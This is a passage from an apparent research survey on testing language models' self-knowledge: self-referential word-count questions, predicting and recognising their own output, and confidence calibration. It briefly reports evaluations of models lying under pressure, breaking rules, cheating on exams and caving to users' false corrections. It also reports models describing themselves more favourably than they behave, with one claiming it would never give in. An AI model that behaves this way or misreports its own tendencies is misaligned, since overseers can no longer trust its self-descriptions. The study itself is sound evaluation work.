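| Is Paris in France? | yes | yes | "yes" |
| Will you answer yes or no? | yes | yes | "yes" |
| Will you answer no? | no | yes | none |
| Will you answer yes? | yes | no | both |

A scorer has to work out which answers can be correct before testing any model. If models must answer yes or no, they all score 0% on "Will you answer no?" and 100% on "Will you answer yes?", regardless of ability. If they can reply freely, the best reply to "Will you answer no?" is that neither word would be right, and the scoring rule has to give credit for that.

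The number of correct replies also depends on the format. "One", "Two words" and "My answer contains five words" all state their own word count correctly, so the scorer has to count the words in each reply. If the tester requires a single number word, only "one" is correct. If the question asks for the number of letters in a one-word answer, only "four" is correct in English, and French has no correct answer. *Trois* has five letters, *cinq* has four, *quatre* has six and *six* has three, so repeatedly correcting the answer leads back to *trois*.

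A question about its own answer can have more than one right answer, and the second is easy to overlook. In *What Happens When You Ask LLMs to Analyse Their Own Answers?*, Haastrup Elijah asked four chatbots how many times the letter "a" appeared in their response. Gemini replied, "There are exactly 3 occurrences of the letter 'a' in this response," and ChatGPT replied "0". Both were correct, but Elijah credited only Gemini. Grok's "Zero" would also have been correct on its own, but Grok added that there was no letter "a" in it, and that remark contained the letter.

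Grok's mistake shows that the scorer must also decide where the reply begins and ends. Artificial Analysis' *Basis Eval*, an undated page from a company that compares AI models, shows seven replies to "How many words are there in your response to this prompt". Only "This response contains five words." is right. Another, "There are 12 words in my response to this prompt", has ten. A third began with a seven-word sentence, counted its words, and gave a total of seven, although the counting made the reply much longer.

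Even the correct reply is weak evidence that the model counted, because "This sentence has five words" is a common example that it may have seen in training. A tester can guard against this by requiring an unusual opening phrase.

### Why paradox tests need solvable questions

As with nonsense questions, a test of only paradoxes would reward a model for objecting to everything, so it also needs self-referential questions that have an answer.

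Bae (2026), in *Phantom Paradoxes*, built self-referential items from statements about one another's truth. In one example, A says that B is true, B says that C is false, and C says that A is false and B is true. Following the references never settles which statements are true, because the truth of each depends on another. But trying all eight combinations of true and false shows that exactly one is consistent, with A and B true and C false. Bae writes the condition as x = F(x), where x lists the truth values assigned to the statements and F(x) lists the values they would have under that assignment. This equation has no solution for "This sentence is false" and two for "This sentence is true."

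The main test used 56 circular systems with exactly one solution. Each had a non-circular twin with the same solution, made by replacing enough references with TRUE or FALSE to break the loop. Four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters answered 72% of the twins correctly but only 32% of the circular systems. They called the circular systems inconsistent 31 percentage points more often than the twins, although every system had a solution. This difference ranged from 57 points for Gemma-2-9B to 12 points for two other models, and for one of those two it could have been chance.

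Difficulty alone does not explain these verdicts. When Bae rewrote the circular systems as plain logical constraints that never mentioned truth, the models solved even fewer of them (18%) but called them inconsistent much less often. Unfamiliar wording is not a good explanation either, since every model gave the circular text a higher probability per token than the rewritten version.

The models correctly recognised 64% of the inconsistent circular systems but also called 43% of the solvable ones inconsistent, giving a balanced accuracy of only about 60%. Bae's statements refer to one another rather than to the model's reply, so the result may not fully apply to questions such as "Will you answer no?"

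### Putting the number before the words

A model that writes one token at a time cannot change a token it has already written. In "My answer contains five words", it writes "five" after only three words, so it must already have planned for exactly one more word to follow. "Six words make up my answer" is harder because the number comes first. The opening "The number of words in this sentence is" makes the task easier because the model can count the eight words already written and add one for the number itself.

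A model can also make up for a poorly chosen number by fitting the rest of the sentence to it. After "My answer contains ten", the ending "words" would make the sentence false, but "words if you count each one" makes it true. Either way, the model has to control the exact length of text it has not yet written.

Models have some information about that length. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a simple linear formula applied to a model's hidden states can accurately predict how many tokens remain in its reply. The estimate jumps when the model writes a word such as "Wait" and starts to reconsider. Shifting the hidden states along the direction the formula uses also changes the length of the reply.

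Models are much worse at putting this information into words. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which models estimated the length of their answer in tokens before writing it. For models without instruction training, the estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, even when the prompt included examples. Instruction-trained models did slightly better, but predictions from hidden states were still far more accurate. However, the experiment compared each estimate with an answer from a separate run, so it could not detect whether a model would adjust its answer to match its own estimate. An estimate that is close for a long answer may also be useless for questions that refer to their own answer, where an error of one word makes the reply false.

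Most current models write a reply from start to finish, but a diffusion language model starts with a block of tokens and revises the whole block in repeated steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that one such model settles the length of its reply before the content. When asked a question about square numbers, it first wrote 9 as the answer, then filled in its reasoning and changed the answer to 8. A model like this could in principle correct a word count at the start of its reply after writing the rest, though the experiment did not test that.

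Ordinary models can get the same benefit from a chain of thought by drafting a sentence, counting its words, correcting the number and then copying out the result. For most wordings one correction is enough, because replacing "four" with "five" does not change the number of words. In one reply on the Artificial Analysis page, the method went wrong because the model kept changing the sentence as well as the number, so each count applied to wording that it then dropped. Its eighth candidate, "There are seven words in this response", kept the wording of the seventh and stated its own length correctly. But the drafts were part of the visible reply, which ran to several hundred words. If the harness had hidden them and shown only the last sentence, the reply would have earned full marks.

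Gemini answered Elijah's question more systematically, by writing a short program to search directly for a fixed point. The program tried one number after another in a set sentence until the number matched the sentence's letter count. This shows that Gemini could turn the puzzle into a program and had a tool to run it, but it is little evidence of whether the model could have counted the letters unaided.

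### *I am a Strange Dataset*

*I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) was the first benchmark for this kind of language. Four experts wrote 208 pairs of statements, 200 of them for the main test. The statements in each pair begin the same way but have different endings with the same number of words. One ending is true of the completed statement, while the other would be true only of the unfinished beginning.

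One item begins "The penultimate word in this sentence is". The penultimate word so far is "sentence", but adding "sentence" at the end makes "is" the penultimate word, so the correct ending is "is". Another item, "The number of words in this sentence is", should end with "nine". A model that answers "eight" has left out the word it is adding. Other items cover spelling, grammar, the shape of the text on the page or whether a piece of program code will ever stop.

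In the generation task, a model gets a point if it gives the true ending a higher probability than the false one. In the verification task, it is given each completed statement separately and judges whether it is true. It gets 1 point for judging both statements in a pair correctly and half a point for only one, so a model that always answers "true" scores 50%. A relative version, which is fairer when a statement is ambiguous, gives the point if the model leans more towards "true" for the true statement than for the false one.

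| Task | GPT-4 | Best other model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | not tested | 57% (Llama 2 70B) | not tested |
| Verification, no examples | 59% | 59% (Mixtral) | not tested |
| Verification, with examples | 60% | 55% (Llama 2 70B) | 89% |
| Relative verification, with examples | 66% | 61% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 93% |
| Verification, with a chain of thought | 66% | 53% (Claude 2) | not tested |

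GPT-4 was the only model that beat chance on every measure it took. It could not take the generation task because OpenAI's service did not provide the necessary probabilities. The human scores come from online workers who had passed a five-question qualifying test. These scores combine up to ten judgements per statement, which cancels out some individual mistakes, so one person working alone would probably score lower. Still, pooling is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 30 points.

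The chain-of-thought scores need careful interpretation. The basic version of Llama 2 70B scored 2.5%, far below chance, because the scorer searched for the words "true" and "false" and many replies from the open models contained neither. GPT-4 sometimes reached the right verdict through bad reasoning. For example, according to one true statement, the digit "1" appears in that statement "exactly 1 plus one times". GPT-4 accepted this after counting one digit and one word "one", but the digit appears twice.

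To test whether self-reference was the obstacle, Thrush and colleagues rewrote 95 pairs as statements about another sentence. In one control, the model reads "The number of words in the following sentence is nine", followed by that sentence. The model still has to count, but the statement it judges no longer refers to itself. Most models stayed around chance on the controls too, so their failures on the main test are weak evidence that self-reference caused them. GPT-4 did 12 points better on the controls when it had no examples. Its gains on the other four measures ranged from 1 to 11 points and could have been chance.

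### Results from newer models

There appear to be no published scores on *I am a Strange Dataset* for models from 2025 or 2026. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) still cites the near-chance results from 2024, and *Speaking of Language* (2026) lists understanding self-referential language among its research directions. A new run would need fresh items because, although Thrush and colleagues encrypted their data to keep it out of training sets, the paper prints many examples in plain text.

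The nearest recent evidence is from *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026), which tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. One of its 36 instructions is to write a sentence that correctly reports its own word count, which a program then checks. The models succeeded 22% of the time on average when given only this instruction, and 13% across all tests of it, most of which included other instructions. These figures can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 66%, because a model is much less likely to write a correct sentence by chance than to choose correctly between "true" and "false".

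In the same test, the models almost always produced a requested number of sentences or paragraphs when that was their only instruction. But the instruction to write 40 to 60 words in total was among the hardest, even though it involves no self-reference, so controlling word count is difficult in itself.

The models also vary widely around the 22% average, and some failures may come from the test harness. A model that uses up its tokens on drafting may never reach its final sentence. With a limit of 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096, Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth to second place in the overall ranking. Telling the models to plan first did not help them follow more instructions at once, but a larger token limit did help DeepSeek V4 Pro.

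### Planning, counting or tokenisation

A wrong word count can come from poor planning, poor counting or a failure to include the reply itself in the count. Four tasks with similar sentences can separate these causes, provided the model has to answer without drafting first:

| Task | Must count words | Must plan ahead | Refers to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the words in a sentence the tester supplies | yes | no | no |
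| Write a sentence of exactly seven words | yes | yes | no |
| Complete "The number of words in this sentence is" | yes | hardly | yes |
| Begin a reply with the number of words it will contain | yes | yes | yes |

If a model miscounts the words in the supplied sentence, its problem with counting is enough to explain its failures on the other tasks. If it counts that sentence correctly but cannot write one of seven words, the cause is more likely planning. If it does both but completes the third sentence with "eight", it probably did not count the word it was adding. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) similarly separates measuring from planning by asking models for summaries of a set length, then feeding each summary back to the same model and asking how long it is.

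GPT-4's results on *I am a Strange Dataset* suggest that counting is one source of its errors. It scored between 53% and 56%, close to chance, on the 62 pairs that involved arithmetic or counting, and between 62% and 73% on the 94 pairs about words such as "all", "none" and "not". The two groups overlap and differ in other ways, but both consist of self-referential statements, so self-reference alone cannot explain the difference.

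Counting errors may come from tokenisation, since a model receives tokens rather than words. Thrush and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it. A tester could do so with pairs of sentences that have the same number of words, one made of common words that are single tokens and the other of rare words that the tokeniser splits into several. If a model miscounts only the sentences with rare words, tokenisation is a better explanation than a general inability to count.

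## Asking a model to predict or recognise its own output

A tester gives a model the words "Near the summits of Mount" and records how it continues. In a new conversation, the tester quotes the same words and asks for the second letter of the continuation the model would write. If the model first wrote "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". That answer is fixed before the model starts to reply, whereas the word count of a reply is not.

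Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, use this example to explain their test. The conversation has to be new so that the model can't read its earlier answer. The question has to be about a property of the answer, such as a letter, because a model asked "What would you say to this?" can ignore that framing and respond to the rest. Binder and colleagues also forbade a chain of thought so that the model could not write out its continuation first. Other properties they used include whether a number would be even and whether a business decision would favour wealth. Whether an answer would be right is also a property, but it depends on the facts as well as on the model.

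Without a chain of thought, the model has to work out the letter from the quoted words within its hidden states. Binder and colleagues suggest that it may do this by self-simulation, internally producing the answer it would give and then identifying the property from that answer. But a model could also score well without self-simulation, for instance if most of its answers have the same second letter.

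### Measuring a self-advantage

The lowest bar is therefore the baseline of always giving the commonest answer. Another model's score is a stricter comparison, since an outsider can predict much of what a model does. Let A(P, M) be the share of questions about model M's output that predictor P answers correctly. The self-advantage of M over another model N is

A(M, M) − A(N, M).

In an invented example, model M names a mammal in response to 70% of a set of prompts, so always predicting "mammal" is 70% accurate. M predicts its own answers with 74% accuracy, and another model, N, predicts them with 73%. M beats the baseline by 4 points, but N beats it by 3, so only 1 point of M's gain is possible evidence of self-knowledge. If each model answered 1,000 questions and their errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies would be about 2 points, so a 1-point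 gap could easily be chance.

Researchers look for a self-advantage because it may indicate privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and records lacks. The comparison is fair only if N has the same records and is capable enough to use them. Testing the pair in both directions helps because, if N also predicts itself better than M predicts N, general ability cannot explain both results.

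### Training models to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues worked with GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B, which much stronger models have since replaced. Before any extra training, these models predicted their own output about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers then finetuned (further trained) each model on roughly 30,000 questions about its own answers. The training questions came from six data sets and the test questions from six others, but both sets asked about the same properties of the answers. For example, a model might be trained to predict the second letter of its continuations of Wikipedia sentences, then tested on predicting the second letter of the next animal it would add to a list.

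Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting its own answers from 32.6% to 49.4%. Some of this gain may come from fewer refusals. Untrained models refused about half of the questions about their own hypothetical answers, and each refusal counted as wrong, which capped their accuracy at about 50%. The trained models almost always answered, so refusals hardly affect comparisons between them.

To measure the self-advantage, Binder and colleagues trained other models on the same examples. GPT-4o learned from Llama's answers and Llama from GPT-4o's.

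| Model whose answers are predicted | Accuracy of its own forecasts | Accuracy of the other model's forecasts | Self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 16.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) | 12.8 points |

The advantage held in both directions, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-3.5's advantage was only 0.8 points. More examples did not seem to help models predict another model's output, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

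Another experiment compared whole distributions of answers. If a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, its forecast for the second letter should be "a" 70% of the time. On such a test, the average gap between Llama's forecasts and its actual behaviour fell from 23.0 points before training to 8.7 points after. Training GPT-4o or Llama on other models' behaviour helped much less, and cross-trained forecasts were still off by 21.3 points. The training examples contained only each model's most probable answer, so they gave no direct information about its less likely answers. Llama's forecasts improved less consistently for other properties, such as whether it would choose the more ethical option.

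After GPT-4o had learned to predict its own behaviour, Binder and colleagues also changed that behaviour by finetuning the model again, this time on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new training data contained no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where GPT-4o's answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If the model had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour, its predictions should have matched the old answers more often.

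Self-simulation would explain both results, because a simulated answer changes along with the real one. It would also explain some of the failures. The models could not beat the baseline when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the main character's name in a story they would write or the sentiment of a film review they would write. A network may be able to work out one word internally before it replies, but probably not a whole story.

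In other cases, a model predicted itself well but no better than another model did. Llama learned to predict whether it would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?", with 74.5% accuracy against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on the same records, predicted Llama's behaviour with 76.5% accuracy. This behaviour was evidently regular enough for another model to learn from examples.

The skill was also narrow. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, and includes tasks on predicting their own output. According to Lindsey's summary of the original results in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did somewhat well at such predictions. When Binder and colleagues tested their self-trained GPT-4o on the data set, it scored 41%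 on Predict Tokens, a task very close to its training, compared with 26% for both the original model and a control trained on similar tasks without predicting itself. On the whole data set, the self-trained model scored 48%, the control 49% and the original 47%.

### Judgments, probabilities and the similarity objection

In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, the later version of their paper on grammar questions, Hu and Levy (2023) found that the answers models gave when asked about language were generally worse than judgments taken directly from the probabilities they assign to text. The two also agreed less the further a question was from next-word prediction. Asking for the next word after "The keys to the cabinet" is close to what the network already computes, while asking whether a whole sentence is acceptable English is further from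 it.

Hu and Levy's comparison left open whether a model's judgments reflect its own probabilities in particular. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. For a pair of sentences S₁ and S₂, such as one with "keys are" and one with "keys is", they measured a model's direct preference as

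ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

They then asked the model which of the two sentences, labelled 1 and 2, was better, and measured in the same way how strongly it preferred one label. They averaged the results over both orders of the sentences to cancel out any bias towards answering "1". This gave a second measure of preference, ΔMeta. If a model can use its own probabilities when it answers, its ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches any other model's.

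However, a better match with itself would not be enough, since a model may predict itself best only because no other model resembles it as closely. This is the similarity objection. Suppose model M and a near-twin T would continue 90% of a set of openings in the same way, while M and an unrelated model N agree on only 50%. Each model is asked to predict M, and does so by working out what it would say itself. If we ignore different words that happen to share a letter, M scores 100%, T 90% and N 50%. M has a self-advantage of 50 points over N and 10 over T, although all three used the same method.

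In the example, each model's score equals its agreement with M. On a graph of score against agreement, M is at the end of the same straight line as T and N. By Song and colleagues' standard, a model introspects only if it scores above that line. They therefore included very closely related models, such as versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random numbers used to start training.

Song and colleagues tested 294 pairs of sentences on which the models disagreed to some extent. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of its near-twins or other models in the same family. The match was detectably worse only with unrelated models, where the correlation was just 0.03 lower. When Song and colleagues allowed for how similar the models' probabilities were, they found that the models' judgments matched their own probabilities slightly less well than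 expected.

The models also showed no self-advantage when they compared possible next words. Song and colleagues used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. On ordinary text, all competent models favour the word that actually follows, so they agree with one another whether or not they have access to their own probabilities. Nonsense has no correct continuation, so individual quirks should be easier to detect, but the models showed no self-advantage there either.

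The models' judgments were mostly correct, so they had not simply misunderstood the questions. Those with at least 70 billion parameters were even more accurate when asked than when measured by their probabilities, while the smaller ones did better by their probabilities, as Hu and Levy would have expected. But the two measures were only weakly correlated, at most 0.25 even within one model, which might make a slight self-advantage hard to detect. Song and colleagues also did no finetuning and tested no closed models.

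The objection applies to the earlier result because Binder and colleagues compared models that differ in many ways. The example of M and N shows how a model could have a large self-advantage over such models without any special information about itself. Their experiment with changed behaviour does not remove the problem, since a model that answers by its own inclinations will follow any change in them. The objection still allows that M predicts its answers by simulating them, and disputes only that this gives M special information about M. The near-twin in the example simulates an answer too, and gets most predictions right because its answer is usually the same as M's.

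Lindsey, whose own experiments plant concepts in a model's hidden states, takes a middle position. He accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models and attributes this to their privileged access to the concepts they have learned. He does not think the results demonstrate that models are explicitly aware of their own processing. Part of this disagreement is about the word "outsider". An observer with an exact copy of a model could run the copy and predict everything, so no test could show that the model has privileged access relative to that observer. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, notes that a definition of privileged access must therefore limit the observer, for instance by allowing it less computation or withholding the random starting point and the order of the training data.

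### Single answers and general tendencies

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for a self-advantage in newer models without finetuning them. Their Introspect-Bench has four kinds of task, mostly without a chain of thought:

- The model predicts a particular word near the start of its reply.
- It reads an ethical dilemma and predicts how likely it would be to choose each option after reasoning at length.
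- It reads a text it wrote and picks out which of several similar prompts produced it.
- It writes clues to a secret word, and a fresh copy of the model guesses the word.

Naphade and colleagues also asked models to predict one another. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). But they did not control for similarity between models, so a very similar model might have done just as well.

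The tasks also differ in how informative they are. Every model scored above 90% in the clue game, which leaves little room for differences. Most scores on the prompt-identification task were between 36% and 47%. The paper's main text describes five options, which would make these scores about twice the guessing rate. The prompt printed in its appendix has only three, which would put them not far above it.

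As a control for the dilemmas, Naphade and colleagues asked each model for a quick decision as well as a forecast of its decision after reasoning. GPT-5.2's forecasts were closer to its later decisions than its quick decisions were, so it was not just forecasting its first reaction. But the request for a forecast also told the model that step-by-step reasoning would follow, which may have led it to weigh the dilemma more carefully. Asking the model what a careful AI system in general would decide could test that explanation.

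Blandfort and Pawar (2026) built *Strangers to Themselves* around this kind of control. They asked about tendencies across many situations, using nine existing evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking company rules and cheating on a graded exam. In one evaluation, they measured for each exam subject how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user insisted on a different one. The model then had to predict its rate for each subject. The score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and 0 if the predictions don't help tell the subjects apart. The table gives the average correlation across the evaluations and 12 model configurations.

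| What the question contains | Model's answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Including the exact test questions helped, but using the word "you" did not. The last column makes the other models look somewhat better than they are, because averaging many answers cancels out individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also compared each model's answers with other models' behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour, a self-advantage of only 0.02.

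The models did describe themselves more favourably than AI in general. Given only a description of the situation, they estimated their own rates at about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI agent on six evaluations where a high rate is harmful. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's false correction in any subject. A tester can't learn from such flat denials which situations are riskier, which may explain why questions about AI in general worked better.

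A null result means little if all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that only about 4% of the reliable variation in exam accuracy across subjects was specific to a model, since all the models scored lower on the same subjects. For some tests of rule-breaking by AI agents, the figure was about 97%, so self-descriptions had much more model-specific behaviour to capture. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not describe themselves detectably better than smaller models did, though the uncertainty allows for a modest improvement.

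### Why the results disagree

| Study | What the model predicts | Trained for the task? | Outside comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | A property of one short answer | Yes | Other models trained on the same examples | Self-advantage of 13 to 17 points for GPT-4o and Llama |
| Song and colleagues | Which sentence or word it finds more probable | No | Other models, including near-twins | None beyond similarity |
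| Naphade and colleagues | A word, a decision, a prompt or a guess | No | Other models, without a similarity control | Better than other models on average |
| Blandfort and Pawar | How often it does something | No, in the main tests | Other models and AI in general | Almost none (0.02) |

Binder and colleagues asked models to predict single answers, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about tendencies, such as how often a model would give in to users across hundreds of conversations. A model has to compute its answer to a single prompt anyway, so training may only need to connect that computation to a question about the answer. The model doesn't compute how often it gives in across conversations during any one of them. Blandfort and Pawar offer this explanation, and their finetuning results support it. When they trained models on single prompts, as Binder and colleagues had done, the models got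 better at predicting single answers but not tendencies. Training on measured rates helped models predict the same kind of rate, but it also changed their behaviour, so the forecasts partly described the model as it had been before training. A tester who finetunes a model has to record its answers again afterwards.

A model's advantage in predicting itself also depends on whether an outsider can learn the behaviour from examples. A model's choice of which animal to add to a list is arbitrary, so thousands of examples may not reveal the next one. Giving in to "Are you sure?" follows broader patterns, and Llama had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found no advantage when models predicted how their behaviour would change if their input were different. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict both themselves and the other model,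 and the outsider did as well as the model itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a result in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than that of other models. An outsider can often estimate the temperature from the text, because a high setting tends to make it stranger.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's own explanations help others predict its behaviour more than explanations from outside models do, even when the outside models are stronger. But none of the outside models came from the same family as the model they explained, so the advantage could again come from similarity.

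Combining the two best designs would help settle the matter. A tester could take two models that differ only in their random starting point, finetune both on the first model's answers to short prompts, and compare how well each predicts the first model's answers to prompts where the two models answer differently. On those prompts, the second model will often be wrong if it relies on its own inclinations. If it still predicts the first model as well as that model predicts itself, the examples alone are enough to produce that accuracy. If it does worse, the first model has an advantage that the shared examples do not supply, and the tester would have to check whether the gap is larger than the models' remaining differences can explain.

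### "Did you write this?"

In a recognition test, the model reads a text and decides whether it wrote that text. A tester can ask for a yes or no, show two texts and ask which is the model's own, or ask which of several named models is the author. The result matters for models used as judges, because a judge that recognises its own writing may favour it.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models can recognise their own summaries. Several could to some extent without special training, and finetuning on a small number of examples made them much better at it. Finetuning on different tasks produced versions that varied in this ability, and the better a version recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. This is better evidence of a causal link than a comparison of unrelated models would be, though Panickssery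 and colleagues call it initial evidence.

*From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) summarises two later findings that support the same conclusion. Laine and colleagues found that larger models could recognise their own continuations of a text, though the results depended on the prompt. Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery found that the instruction-trained version of Llama 3 8B recognised its own writing on several tasks, while the base version did poorly. They also found a direction in the model's hidden states that controlled its claims of authorship. Shifting the hidden states along this direction could make the model claim or disown arbitrary texts without any change to the texts themselves.

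*Know Thyself?* (2025) came to the opposite conclusion after testing ten models on texts written by the same ten. When the models had to name the author of a text, their accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 always named itself, so it was right only about its own texts.

The same models also answered yes-or-no questions about whether they had written a text. Other models had written nine in ten of the texts, so always answering "no" would have been 90% accurate. Most models scored below that, but this is weaker evidence of failure than it appears. For example, a model that recognises 80% of its own texts and wrongly claims 20% of the others is only 80% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is also 80%, compared with 50% for a model that always gives the same answer. The near-chance results on naming the author are stronger evidence of failure.

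Differences in format may explain some of the conflicting results. Given two texts, a model only has to pick the one more like its own writing, but given one, it must judge whether the text is similar enough. In a paired test, however, a model might choose whichever text it rates higher. It would then appear to recognise its own writing when paired with a weaker writer's text but not a stronger one's. A tester can check for this by using both weaker and stronger writers, with replies to the same prompt that are similar in length and layout.

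Even reliable recognition would not establish privileged access, because the text itself can contain enough clues to identify the model that wrote it. Blandfort and Pawar cite research in which ordinary classifiers did this with high accuracy. A tester would again have to measure the self-advantage, by giving another capable model samples of M's writing, asking it which new texts M wrote, and checking whether M does better.

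## Asking a model whether its answer is right

If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a tester can ask how likely that answer is to be right. A good estimate depends on the facts about Australia as well as the model's own inclinations, because the model was inclined to say "Sydney" even though the capital is Canberra. Testers ask such questions mainly to find out whether users can rely on a model's confidence to judge when to trust it.

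### Three sources of confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave a model a question and the answer it had proposed, asked whether that answer was (A) true or (B) false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "(A)". They call this probability P(True). Computing it requires access to the model's token probabilities.

A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. This works with any chatbot, but the stated confidence is text the model has learned to write. According to *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models tend to round their percentages to the nearest 5%, as people do.

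A tester can estimate a model's confidence without a meta-question by asking the original question several times in separate conversations, at a temperature above zero, and counting how often each answer appears. If the model answers "Canberra" four times out of five, the confidence in that answer is 80%. This takes five times as much compute as asking once, someone has to decide which differently worded replies agree, and it cannot expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

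All three methods judge a finished answer. A tester can instead ask the model to predict its success before it tries. A finished answer may contain a visible error, but a model predicting its success has only the question to go on. A finished answer is also either right or wrong, while a prediction should match the model's success rate, so a model that would succeed in 20 of 30 attempts should predict 67%. A high success rate doesn't always reflect knowledge. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100, a random pick would be right about three times in four, an example Kadavath and colleagues credit to the researcher Owain Evans.

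### Calibration and discrimination

Let pᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy in groups. The tester sorts N answers into bins by confidence, such as 50–59% and 60–69%, and takes the gap between average confidence p̄ and the share of right answers ȳ in each bin b. Bins count in proportion to their number of answers, n:

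ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|.

The Brier score is the average squared error of the individual confidences:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A perfect score is zero on both measures, and a model that always says 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. The AUROC, which Wagner used to separate bad questions from sound ones, is here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the confidence values.

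Suppose that three invented models each answer the same ten questions and get the same six right:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in answers 1–4 (right) | 60% | 99% | 80% |
| Confidence in answers 5–6 (right) | 60% | 99% | 40% |
| Confidence in answer 7 (wrong) | 60% | 90% | 80% |
| Confidence in answers 8–10 (wrong) | 60% | 90% | 40% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
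| AUROC | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time, so its calibration is perfect. But because its confidence never varies, it doesn't help identify the four wrong answers. Each right answer adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to its Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.36, for an average of 0.24. Confidence is tied in all 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so its AUROC is 0.5.

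Model B averages 95% confidence and is badly overconfident, but its confidence is higher on every right answer than on any wrong one. A user who learned that 90% from this model means "wrong" could sort its answers perfectly. Model C is calibrated and somewhat informative. Its answers form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 2. Counting each tie as half gives (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71.

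With enough test answers, a developer can correct B's calibration without changing the model, by replacing each confidence level it states with the accuracy measured at that level. No such mapping can help A, because it would shift the stated confidence for all ten answers together.

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. If a model's confidence is 90% for half its answers and 10% for the rest, and half the answers in each group are right, ECE is 0 with one wide bin and 0.4 with two narrow ones. The Brier score avoids bins but depends on accuracy. If a model's confidence always equals its overall accuracy a, its score is a(1 − a), which is 0.24 when a is 60% and 0.09 when a is 90%, although in both cases its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

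### Early results and unfamiliar tasks

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters, mostly before any post-training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' probabilities closely matched their accuracy. But when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration dropped, and the largest model chose that option too rarely.

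The model was worse at judging its own free-form answers. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was around 50%. Including twenty examples from the same task improved calibration considerably, as did showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them. The sampled answers helped less when the answers were long, such as programs. Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than their own, perhaps because a model is more likely to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

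Kadavath and colleagues added an output to the model that estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before the model writes one. They sampled 30 answers to each question in a trivia collection and trained the model to predict the share that were right. The table compares this predictor's results on other tasks with those of a second predictor, which was trained on the first four tasks together. Neither was trained on the school mathematics problems.

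| Task | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Trained on trivia only: Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Trained on four tasks: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.11 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
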